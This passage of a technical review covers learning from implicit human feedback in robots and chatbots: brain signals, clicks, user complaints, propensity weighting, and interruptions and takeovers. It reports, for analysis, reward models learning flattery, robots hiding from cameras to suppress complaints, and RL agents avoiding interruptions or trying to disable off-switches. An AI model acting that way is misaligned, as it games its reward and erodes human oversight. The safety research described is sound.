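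Live training captures people's reactions to the robot's current behaviour, but any flaw in the mapping immediately affects how the robot behaves around patients. People may also stop giving feedback. In one of the simulations by Arakawa and colleagues, feedback ended after 30 runs, and an agent that relied entirely on it stopped improving. Recordings let engineers check the mapping and the new policy before people encounter the retrained robot, but they contain no reactions to behaviour the robot hasn't tried. A sensible compromise is to train on a few weeks of recordings, test the result, release it, and record again.

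### Rewards from brain signals

The simulated arm in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* also learned from recordings. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that a person had just perceived an error, and the arm received 1 − *p* as part of its reward. The table shows the share of attempts in which the arm picked up the object and placed it correctly.

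| Reward | First third of training | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With brain signals | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense, handmade | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The brain signals, however, came from an older dataset of 12 people watching a different robot, and the software replayed them while this arm trained. A replayed signal can guide the arm only if something picks a recording of a perceived error when the arm makes a mistake. The researchers don't describe how they matched recordings to movements. If they used a programmed rule, the judgement of each movement came from that rule, and the brain signals only added realistic noise. The study is therefore better evidence that an arm can learn from an unreliable error signal than that it can learn from the brain signals of someone watching it.

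The formula 1 − *p* would also work badly in a corridor, because it rewards the robot for every calm moment. With one score every three seconds and *p* at 0.05 when nothing is happening, a robot that parked by the wall for ten minutes would earn 190 points, compared with 10 for a delivery. The arm's attempts were all the same length, so it could not gain by taking longer. A corridor robot should instead receive the usual value of *p* minus the current value, which averages zero when nobody is reacting.

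*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same dataset to test how heavily to weight the decoded signal. The researchers changed the formula to 0.5 − *p*, so that a completely uncertain decoder adds nothing. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance. The arm had the fewest collisions at 0.5, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best.

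A designer therefore can't copy the weight from someone else's system. If the penalty for a frown is too high, the robot earns the most reward by hardly moving. The designer has to tune the weight against measures that don't depend on reactions, such as completed deliveries and forced stops.

Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow in the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) found that these signals can be mapped to how well an agent is performing, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) aimed to distinguish several degrees of performance. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a small set of recordings to adjust the reward, the estimated value of an action, and how often training revisits a given moment. Adjusting how often a moment is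 revisited is an interesting option for any unreliable reaction, because a frown could make training revisit an incident more often without labeling the robot's behavior as right or wrong.

### Adding explicit feedback

*Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* (Candon, 2024) proposed two ways for a robot to combine reactions with explicit feedback. The robot could use reactions to decide when to ask for a rating. For example, it might ask if it expected a smile after bringing an ingredient but the cook kept glancing at the recipe. It could also use reactions to judge how strongly someone means a rating, so that pressing "bad" while rolling one's eyes would count for more than pressing it after some hesitation. Neither method requires the designer to assign a reward value to the reaction itself.

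In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon (2025) left both ideas for later and planned first to learn a single reward function from explicit and implicit feedback. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot that hands over pizza ingredients. People give explicit feedback by pressing one of two buttons, and the implicit feedback comes from what they do with the ingredients rather than from their facial expressions. For example, someone who puts the pepperoni on before the cheese presumably wants the robot to hand over the pepperoni first.

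The method, called PIE, describes a person's preferences with eight weights, covering the order of ingredients and how many containers should be on the table at once. It assumes the same weights apply to how the person acts and what they want from the robot. The probability that someone takes action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*s*, *a*)), where *R* is the action's reward for that person and β measures how consistently people act on their preferences. If adding pepperoni first is worth one point more than adding cheese first, a person with β = 1 will do it 73% of the time and a person with β = 0.1 only 52% of the time, so the same choice is good evidence of the first person's preferences but almost no evidence of the second's. PIE treats a press of "good" as a sign that the robot's action was better than the alternatives, and "bad" as a sign that it was worse. It then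 looks for the weights that make all the observed choices and presses most probable.

In simulation, combining the two kinds of feedback clearly worked better than using either alone. The average error in the estimated weights was 0.15 with both, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. But the simulated people rated every robot action and never pressed the wrong button. The evidence was much weaker with 21 real people, who made three pizzas each.

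| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons alone | 1.01 | 47% |
| Actions alone | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The differences in error could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Adding the buttons to the actions lowered the error slightly but did not improve the robot's choices, so most of the benefit seems to have come from people's actions. They also ran the calculations after the sessions, so no participant worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

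The assumption of shared weights is reasonable for two cooks making one pizza, but doubtful for a porter and a robot in a corridor. A porter who takes corners fast because he is late doesn't want the robot to do the same. His actions could still show what he wants from the robot if the designer modelled his role and the robot's separately. For instance, if he regularly waits for the robot to clear a doorway before moving a bed, he probably wants more room there.

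Explicit feedback can also supply the labels that Cui and colleagues used money to obtain. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) contributes REACT, a database of both reactions and deliberate ratings from people interacting with robots over time. A hospital could ask a few staff members to rate the robot during a trial and learn how their ratings relate to stops, swerves and detours, though visitors' reactions may not follow the same pattern. Reminders would help, since Candon's earlier work found that people gave feedback sooner and more often if the robot reminded them just before it changed its behaviour.

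Vision-language models offer another source of reward that doesn't depend on reactions. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses them to score images of a robot's task frame by frame. Such a model might recognise from the robot's camera that the robot has blocked a bed in a corridor, even if the porter's face is out of view. Reactions could show which of the many things the model recognises bother people. *EDITH* (2026) treats people's gaze and other nonverbal behaviour, recorded by smart glasses, as instructions about what the robot should do next rather than as a reward. A robot that used looks as both instructions and feedback would have to work out which it was seeing, because a nurse staring at the sample drawer may want it opened or may be annoyed that it is still shut.

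## Correcting for missing and uneven feedback

Suppose a hospital tests two behaviours for its delivery robot. Behaviour X annoys 10 people in a waiting room, where the software registers reactions from 80% of annoyed people. Behaviour Y annoys 30 people in a busy corridor, where it registers reactions from only 20%. The robot records about 8 reactions to X and 6 to Y, so training favours Y, even though Y annoyed three times as many people.

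The 80% and 20% are propensities. A propensity, *q*, is the probability that a system observes a given response under the circumstances. In the example of the brisk and patient policies, *q* equals *p* if everyone the robot cuts off is bothered by it. Designers of search engines and recommender systems have worked on the problem of missing feedback for more than twenty years. Their software learns largely from clicks and viewing time, and people click only on results they have seen.

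### What a click means

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked on the first far more. To check whether this was because Google had put the better result first, the researchers had separate judges, who didn't know Google's order, rank the results by how promising they looked.

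In a second round, with usable recordings of 16 students, some students unknowingly received the top two results in swapped order, or the whole page in reverse. When students saw the normal order and clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges also preferred it. They chose the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where the judges preferred that one. With the top two swapped, they chose the second in 7 of 17 such cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that students trusted the search engine's order over their own reading, which the researchers call trust bias.

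Clicks also depended on the alternatives. When the results were in reverse order, students clicked on ones that the judges considered worse. So a click showed that a student thought a result was better than the alternatives, not that the result was good. Similarly, the people training a virtual dog rated it against what they had come to expect.

Joachims and colleagues therefore used clicks only for comparisons. If someone clicks on the third result but not the second, she probably saw the second and passed over it, so the software treats the third as better. These comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time and guessing would have been right half the time. Accuracy stayed at around 80% when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. However, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank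 with Biased Feedback* that the method can only find preferences that contradict the displayed order, so software trained on them tends to reverse that order.

A hospital can make comparisons too, by randomly alternating X and Y in the same corridor. With *q* at 20% for both, the robot would record about 2 reactions to X and 6 to Y, so the hospital could rank them correctly without knowing *q*. But this works only if X and Y are equally noticeable. If X includes a loud beep that makes people look up, more of the people it annoys will react where the camera can see them.

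### Preference and confidence

A viewer who has never watched a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may always be out when it is on. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, dealt with this by splitting each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the viewer has watched the programme and 0 if not. The confidence is

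*c* = 1 + α*r*,

where *r* is the number of times the viewer watched it and α is a constant, for which 40 worked well. The software learns to predict the preferences, and multiplies each squared error by *c*. A programme that someone has watched twice gets a weight of 81, and one she has never watched gets a weight of 1. Not watching therefore counts as evidence of dislike, but only weakly.

They tested the idea on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a variant of the formula that grows more slowly for large *r*. The software ranked about 17,000 programmes for each household, and the researchers checked how far down the list it had placed the programmes that the household first watched the following week. Random lists would put them 50% of the way down on average, and listing the most popular programmes first put them at 16.5%. A model that treated viewing time itself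 as the preference reached 13.4%. Using only 1s and 0s improved this to 10.5%, and adding the confidence weights brought it to 8.6%.

Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched programme the same low weight, mainly to save computation, but suggest that a more careful system would consider whether the viewer could have watched it. A robot can similarly weight a person's silence according to *q*, the chance that it would have detected a reaction if she were annoyed. Suppose half of the people it passes are annoyed and there are no false alarms. Silence then lowers the chance that a person is annoyed from 50% to 17% if *q* is 80%, but only to 44% if *q* is 20%. Silence from someone who was facing the robot two metres away should therefore count for much more than silence from someone walking ahead of it.

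### Dividing by the propensity

Confidence weights keep the robot from treating silence as strong evidence, but they don't make up for the missing reactions. Inverse propensity weighting makes up for them by counting each recorded reaction as 1/*q* reactions, where *q* is the probability that a reaction is recorded. In the example, 8/0.8 = 10 and 6/0.2 = 30, which are the true numbers of annoyed people. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes the same correction for search engines, where a click on a result far down the page counts for more than a click at the top because fewer people see the lower result.

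If person *i* is harmed by an amount *hᵢ* and has a propensity of *qᵢ*, the estimate of the total harm is

*Ĥ* = Σ *hᵢ*/*qᵢ*, summed over the people whose reactions the system recorded.

Each person appears in this sum with probability *qᵢ* and contributes *hᵢ*/*qᵢ* when she does, so her average contribution is *qᵢ* × *hᵢ*/*qᵢ* = *hᵢ*. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided *qᵢ* is above zero for everyone who was harmed. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which applies the method to film ratings, adds that the observations needn't be independent. If friends frown together, the estimate varies more but is still right on average.

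In the example of the brisk and patient policies, the designer would raise the penalty for each registered reaction from 3 points to 3/*q*. The brisk policy cuts in on two people, so it would then earn 6 − 2 × *q* × 3/*q* = 0 points on average, whatever *q* is. The patient policy earns 4 points, so training would favour it.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. If *N* annoyed people react independently, the estimate of *N* has a standard deviation of √(*N*(1 − *q*)/*q*). That is about 1.6 people for X but 11 for Y, so an estimate of 19 or 41 for Y would not be unusual. The correction is still well worth making here, because in repeated trials the uncorrected counts would favour Y about 73% of the time, while the corrected ones would fail to favour X only about 3% of the time.

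With little data, the noise from weighting can outweigh its benefit. When Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel trained ranking software on simulated clicks, ignoring the propensities gave better results on small datasets. On large ones, the weighted method approached the performance of software trained on complete ratings, while the unweighted method hardly improved with more data. A common compromise is clipping, which raises every propensity below a chosen minimum, such as 0.1, to that minimum. This limits how much a single reaction can count, but it undercounts the people least likely to react.

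*Recommendations as Treatments* describes another option, the self-normalised estimator, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights. It often varies less but introduces a small bias. The total must include people who responded and had no complaint. A film site can identify them because contented viewers leave ratings too, but a robot in a corridor can't distinguish a contented visitor from an annoyed one who keeps a straight face.

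Dividing by *q* also magnifies false alarms. If the software registers 6 real reactions and 2 false alarms in the corridor, the estimate for Y rises from 30 to 40. The designer should therefore subtract the expected number of false alarms before dividing. In the brisk and patient example, a penalty of 3/*q* favours patience only if *f*, the number of false alarms every ten seconds, is below 2*q*/3. With *q* at 20%, the limit is 0.8 false alarms a minute.

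Search engines are less vulnerable to mistaken feedback when they correct for results people never looked at. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel prove that, with enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranking comes out best. Their proof assumes that people click by mistake only on results they have looked at, so the correction inflates right and wrong clicks equally. That assumption doesn't carry over to bystanders' reactions, because people scowl at their phones whether or not they have seen the robot.

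### When the propensity is wrong

The hospital in the example doesn't know that *q* is 80% in the waiting room and 20% in the corridor. If it assumes 50% in both places, it estimates that X annoyed 16 people and Y annoyed 12, and still prefers Y.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel measured how likely people are to look at each position in the results (its propensity) on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. If a result gets a quarter as many clicks in tenth place as in first, people are a quarter as likely to look at tenth place. The lowest propensity was about 12% of the one for first place, so no click had to count for more than about eight clicks on the top result. They then trained software on three weeks of clicks weighted this way, and it ranked articles significantly better than the engine's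 hand-tuned formula.

A robot could try something similar by briefly stopping in people's way at random times in both the waiting room and the corridor. If visible reactions were four times as common in the waiting room, the estimate of *q* would be four times as high there. But this comparison would overestimate *q* in the corridor, because a stopped robot is more annoying in a busy corridor than in a waiting room, whereas an article is equally relevant wherever it appears on the page.

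A more reliable method would be to ask some people, just after they pass the robot, whether it bothered them, and then check the recordings of those who say yes. If 10 of 50 people who said yes had reacted visibly, the best estimate of *q* would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The 6 recorded reactions to Y could then represent 18 to 54 annoyed people, and the range would be wider if it also accounted for chance variation in the 6.

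If the designer has to guess a propensity, it is safer to guess high. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, overestimating small propensities still gave better results than ignoring them, while underestimating them could do harm. If the hospital mistakes the corridor's 20% for 40%, it estimates that Y annoyed 15 people, which is too few but still more than X did. If it mistakes the 20% for 5%, it counts each reaction as 20 annoyed people. A behaviour that annoyed only 5 people in the corridor, one of whom reacted, would then seem twice as bad as X.

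The method also assumes that *q* depends only on things the system can observe, but people probably show strong annoyance more often than mild annoyance. Suppose 5 of the 30 people annoyed by Y are furious and 80% of them show it, while the other 25 are mildly irritated and 8% of them show it. The robot again records 6 reactions on average, and *q* is again 20% overall. If engineers then fix whatever caused the mild irritation, the number of annoyed people falls from 30 to 5, but recorded reactions fall only from 6 to 4, so the estimated number of annoyed people falls only from 30 to 20.

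Propensities near zero make the estimate unstable. If the robot cuts in from behind and its camera catches 1% of the reactions, there is a 74% chance that it will record nothing from 30 annoyed people. Each reaction it does record counts as 100 people. Clipping propensities at a minimum of 0.1 would reduce these swings, but the estimate would average 3 people instead of 30. If *q* is exactly zero, no weighting can recover the missing reactions, and the designer has to rely on other measurements, such as how close the robot came to people or how often a bed had to stop.

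The agent can also change the propensity. Suppose the robot learns to perform Y where its camera captures fewer faces, and *q* falls from 20% to 5%. It still annoys 30 people but now records only 1.5 reactions on average. Software that still divides by 0.2 estimates 7.5 annoyed people, fewer than for X, so the correction fails to prevent suppression. A search engine also changes the propensity when it moves a result, but it can look up the right value for the new position. A robot's designer can similarly estimate *q* for each direction of approach, distance and level of lighting, rather than using one value per corridor. There will still be no estimates for behaviour the robot has only just learned.

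### Training chatbots on what users do next

Chatbots also receive feedback that users don't intend as training data, with the advantage that users often put it into words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In longer conversations, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Most of it was negative, perhaps because a satisfied user has less reason to write again. Praise was rare, and some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

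They then trained Vicuna-7B, a small language model, on WildChat conversations in several ways. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage answers that drew praise, discourage those that drew complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
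| Imitate a stronger model's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate its answers to requests where the original answer drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Same, but the stronger model also saw the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing the stronger model the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely. Simply rewarding praise and penalising complaints, the method closest to subtracting points for each frown, made almost no difference on the short questions and lowered the score on the long ones.

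Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the fault lies in how researchers evaluate it. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Language models also graded both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks.

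Another model decided whether a problem had been fixed, and on the real complaints it agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better (0.81) on errors that the researchers had planted, and feedback again helped, raising the smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78%. This is good evidence that complaints help a model revise an answer. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the revisions, so they haven't shown that better judges would have reversed Liu and colleagues' results.

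Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both scores and judges. Their method, a form of self-distillation, uses the model's own ability to learn from a complaint. After the user replies, the software shows the model the conversation again with the reply included, and checks how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original answer. For a word *yᵢ*, conversation *x* and reply *o*, the training signal is

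*Aᵢ* = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*),

where π is the probability that the model gives the word, taking into account the words before it. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a whole sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely. A word whose probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 has an *A* of −1.6, and training makes the model less inclined to write it next time.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. Qwen3-4B gained more on that test (from 37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding questions. Most of the gains were modest, but they required no ratings. But the models learned only from people who wrote back. The researchers started with a curated subset of about 20,000 conversations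 and left out about 6,000 because the user never replied to the first answer. Presumably some of those users had what they needed and others had given up.

A robot could use this method when someone tells it what to do differently, for example if the porter calls out "let the bed through first". A frown doesn't tell the robot what to do differently, so its model would have little to learn from in hindsight.

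Meta has tried using implicit signals to train the AI characters that millions of people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predicted five signals, which were whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or write a comment about the answer. The team kept only two, continuing and the thumbs up, and used them to help select training examples, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' preferences.

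Uneven feedback misled a model trained to predict when users would give a thumbs up in chats with characters. When a character asked a useful clarifying question, users often waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs up, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or saying good night, so the model learned to favour flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the topic, regardless of how good the answer was. Similarly, a robot in a corridor could learn that reactions are rare at night instead of learning which manoeuvres annoy people.

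Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. In comparisons on users' conversations, a reward model scored one version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that training has exploited flaws in the reward model. All of these tests measured how much people used the characters, and people may chat for longer than they would say they want to. A similar measure for a robot would be the number of people who stop to look at it, which would reward the robot for blocking a corridor.

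### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Robots have far fewer events to learn from. Hu and colleagues had about 32 million records of someone watching a programme, and even the small search engine for scientific articles collected more than 7,000 clicks in three weeks. If a delivery robot annoys ten people a day and *q* is 20%, it records two reactions a day. It would need to annoy 400 people, over 40 days, to get the standard deviation of its estimate down to 10%. If *q* were 80%, 25 people would be enough. Raising *q*, with better cameras or by using signals that more people show, may therefore help more than better statistics.

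Experiments with robots also have physical consequences. A search engine that moves a poor result to the top wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but a hospital can't let a robot cut in front of beds at random to find out how many porters react. The hospital can safely measure *q* only for mild behaviours, and has to guess whether the figure holds for dangerous ones. Large weights are also riskier with robots. If one frown counts as 100 annoyed people, the robot might start avoiding a corridor or braking hard for everyone, and someone could walk into it.

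The people who react to a robot are often not the people it serves. People who click on search results are usually searching for themselves, so they benefit when the results improve. In the corridor, however, the laboratory gets its samples sooner while the porter has to stop his bed. Inverse propensity weighting can estimate how many porters minded, but the hospital has to decide how many stopped beds are acceptable for a faster delivery.

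Bystanders can also disappear from the data. A visitor who takes the stairs to avoid the robot leaves no record of her annoyance, and her absence from the corridor makes the robot appear to annoy fewer people. By contrast, a television service has a record of every set-top box, including those whose owners watch very little. A counter at the corridor doors, running on days with and without the robot, would show whether people are staying away.

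## Using interruptions and takeovers as feedback

An interruption, which robotics papers often call an intervention, is any case in which a person stops the robot, overrides it or takes over from it. A robot's log records every press of its stop button, along with the time and what the robot was doing, whereas a camera can miss a frown. Recording an interruption also doesn't require guessing anyone's mood. Because interrupting takes effort, people seldom do it for no reason. Customers of the coffee robot, for example, physically helped it only when it made an error.

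### What an interruption shows

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat the effort as a cost. In their model, a person steps in if what she would do herself is sufficiently better than what she expects the robot to do. For a given action she has in mind, the probability is

*P*(interruption) = Φ(*g* − *c*),

where *g* is how much better her action would be, *c* is the cost of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability.

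Suppose there is a 50% chance that the robot is about to do something bad (*g* = 2) and a 50% chance that it is doing fine (*g* = 0). A nurse next to the stop button can press it easily (*c* = 1), while a porter would have to let go of a bed to press it (*c* = 3).

| | Nurse | Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of interrupting if the robot's behaviour is bad | 84% | 16% |
| Chance of interrupting if it is fine | 16% | 0.1% |
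| Chance that it is bad, given an interruption | 84% | 99% |
| Chance that it is bad, given no interruption | 16% | 46% |

An interruption by the porter is almost conclusive, but his silence says very little. The nurse's silence is informative only if she is watching.

The reason for an interruption can be unclear too. The nurse may stop the robot because it is about to hit someone, because a patient has collapsed nearby, or because a technician needs to change its battery. She may also be overcautious and stop a robot that was about to brake anyway, since she acts on what she expects it to do. Nobody can tell from the log what would have happened if she hadn't stopped it.

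Interruptions often come some time after the mistake that led to them. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, analysed 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm, and compared each of the arm's actions with that of a well-trained policy. The arm's actions were about equally good whether or not people took over, but takeovers tended to follow a period of little progress. A system that attributes a takeover only to the last action before it will therefore often be wrong.

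People's corrections were also often poor. On average, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish after a person's action as after the best available one, and 30% of takeovers moved it further from its goal. These people were supervisors whose job was to help the robot succeed. A porter is more likely to stop a robot because it is coming towards the bed he is pushing than because it has stalled, so the timing of interruptions in a corridor may be quite different.

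### Learning from takeovers

The simplest method is to copy the correction. A person watches the robot, takes control when it goes wrong, and then hands control back. Software records what the person did in each situation and trains the policy to do the same. One version, HG-DAgger, is often used as a baseline for newer methods. It gives the robot examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of an expert doing the job well usually lack.

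The weakness is that the robot also copies bad corrections. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard instead of learning to avoid near-collisions. A delivery robot that copied the nurse's use of the stop button would learn to stop suddenly in front of beds.

RLIF learns from the timing of the takeover instead. It gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0, then trains the policy with reinforcement learning. Because the return includes later rewards, earlier steps that tend to lead to takeovers also get lower returns, so the car can learn to slow down sooner. No one has to write a reward for the task, and the supervisor only needs to recognise that something is wrong, even if she couldn't do the task better herself.

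Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, RLIF reached 64% success with a supervisor at about 10% of the best expert's level, compared with 29% for HG-DAgger. Poor judgement reduced performance more than poor skill did. When a weak supervisor oversaw a simulated walking robot, RLIF scored 103 if the supervisor judged the robot's actions well, 67 if its judgement was mediocre and 34 if it was bad, where 100 is an expert's score.

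The highest possible return in RLIF is zero, which a robot gets if nobody ever intervenes. In the laboratory, a robot can't get this by standing still, because the operator takes over when it isn't making progress. In a hospital corridor, a robot parked by the wall could get it without delivering anything, so a designer would need to add a reward for deliveries.

MILE also learns from the steps at which the person does nothing. It trains the robot's policy, which also stands in for what the person would do, together with a second network that predicts what the person expects the robot to do. The formula above then gives the probability of an interruption at each step, and training adjusts both networks to fit when people stepped in. If the person didn't step in, the policy moves closer to the behaviour she expected, because she evidently found it good enough. If she did, the policy also learns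 to imitate her action.

In a study with ten people, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted interruptions better than a neural network without the formula. But the participants had first watched the robot attempt the task three times, and the method assumes that people know roughly what the robot will do, which isn't true of a visitor who has never seen it. The model also bases its predictions only on the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

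All these methods require someone to keep watching. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the agent asks for help instead. An expert first supervises one or two attempts. The software then learns a score that is low for the expert's actions and high for agent actions that clearly differ from them. The agent asks for help when its planned action scores in the highest 5%, and takes back control once its choices are close enough to the expert's. As it improves, fewer of its actions differ, so it asks less often.

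In a driving simulator, with at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time, this method succeeded on 82% of test drives, nearly as many as the expert (84%). The other interactive methods reached 58% to 62%. All the experts were computer programs that answered immediately and whose answers were always treated as correct. Hospital staff would have to stop what they were doing to respond. The robot would also ask for help where it expects to need it, which may have little to do with what annoys people.

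Unlike RLIF, which penalizes takeovers, Q-OIL adds a bonus to every step under human control to encourage the robot to try similar actions. It also trains the robot to imitate the corrections, but with a low weight. The robot still gets an ordinary reward for finishing the task, so it can later stop following a poor correction.

The obvious danger is that the robot will get stuck on purpose. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, a ten-step takeover is worth 5 points, compared with 1 for finishing the task. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics, which are networks that estimate future return. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, uses the target

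task reward + bonus + γ × (the task critic's estimate for the next step).

The bonus raises the value of the person's action but not of the robot's action that led to the takeover, because the task critic is trained without the bonus. With a single critic, performance got worse as Teegavarapu and colleagues increased the bonus.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into movements. They froze the model and trained a smaller network to adjust its actions. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also has a model of this type, π*0.6, which Teegavarapu and colleagues cite as an example of robots learning from people who steer them towards a goal.

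| Method and task | Human input during training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF: real arm fits a peg into a tight hole | 6 rounds, about 20 minutes in all | 100% |
| RLIF: real arm unfolds a cloth | 7 rounds | 95% |
| MILE: real arm puts a block through a matching hole | 12 supervised attempts | 80% |
| Adaptive requests: simulated driving | About 1,900 steps of expert control | 82% |
| Q-OIL: two real arms put a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 17 takeovers, 18% of steps | 50% |
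| Same task without the bonus | 36 takeovers, 25% of steps | 0% |
| Q-OIL: two real arms pour coffee beans from a test tube | 11% of steps | 70% |
| Same task without the bonus | 24% of steps | 30% |

The tasks are too different for a ranking of the methods. The coffee result comes from ten attempts per method, so the difference could easily be chance, while the bottle result comes from 30. RLIF's perfect score also wasn't repeated in later comparisons. It failed to learn within the time allowed when four people supervised simulated arms for Teegavarapu and colleagues, and it was unreliable with little data in Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations.

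### Safe interruptibility

Engineers also want an emergency stop to keep working, which requires an agent that neither seeks nor avoids being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines this requirement. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates it using three components: a rule for when someone tries to interrupt, the probability θ that the interruption takes effect, and the behaviour it imposes. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

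Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving reward *r* and reaching situation *s*′, it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions *a*′. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, moves it towards *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

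Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for getting through a ward and 7 for driving around it. On half of its trips through the ward, a nurse stops it and it earns nothing. Q-learning values entering the ward at 10 points, because its update assumes that the robot will take the best next action and keep driving. Sarsa counts the interrupted trips too, so it values entering the ward at 5 points and the robot learns to go around. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses the next action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, even when the nurse imposed a different one.

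Q-learning meets the definition only under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so θ can approach 1 only slowly. The training data must also record the action the robot carried out. If the log records "drive on" when the nurse made the robot stand still, the robot will learn that driving on often leaves it where it is. Finally, in El Mhamdi and colleagues' version, the reward for an action must not depend on whether anyone interrupts. RLIF's −1 violates this condition, so switching to Q-learning would not make RLIF safely interruptible.

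*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that other algorithms also differ in how they respond to interruptions. Some ignore them entirely, while others go to various lengths to avoid those that lower their reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that covers this work, reports that one version of Sarsa tries to disable its off-switch.

Making each robot safely interruptible on its own isn't enough when there are several. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when the car behind is too close. So the rear car learns to tailgate, and Adam can no longer brake safely even on snow. Similarly, two delivery robots driving in convoy could make a nurse reluctant to stop the first one.

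### What a penalty teaches

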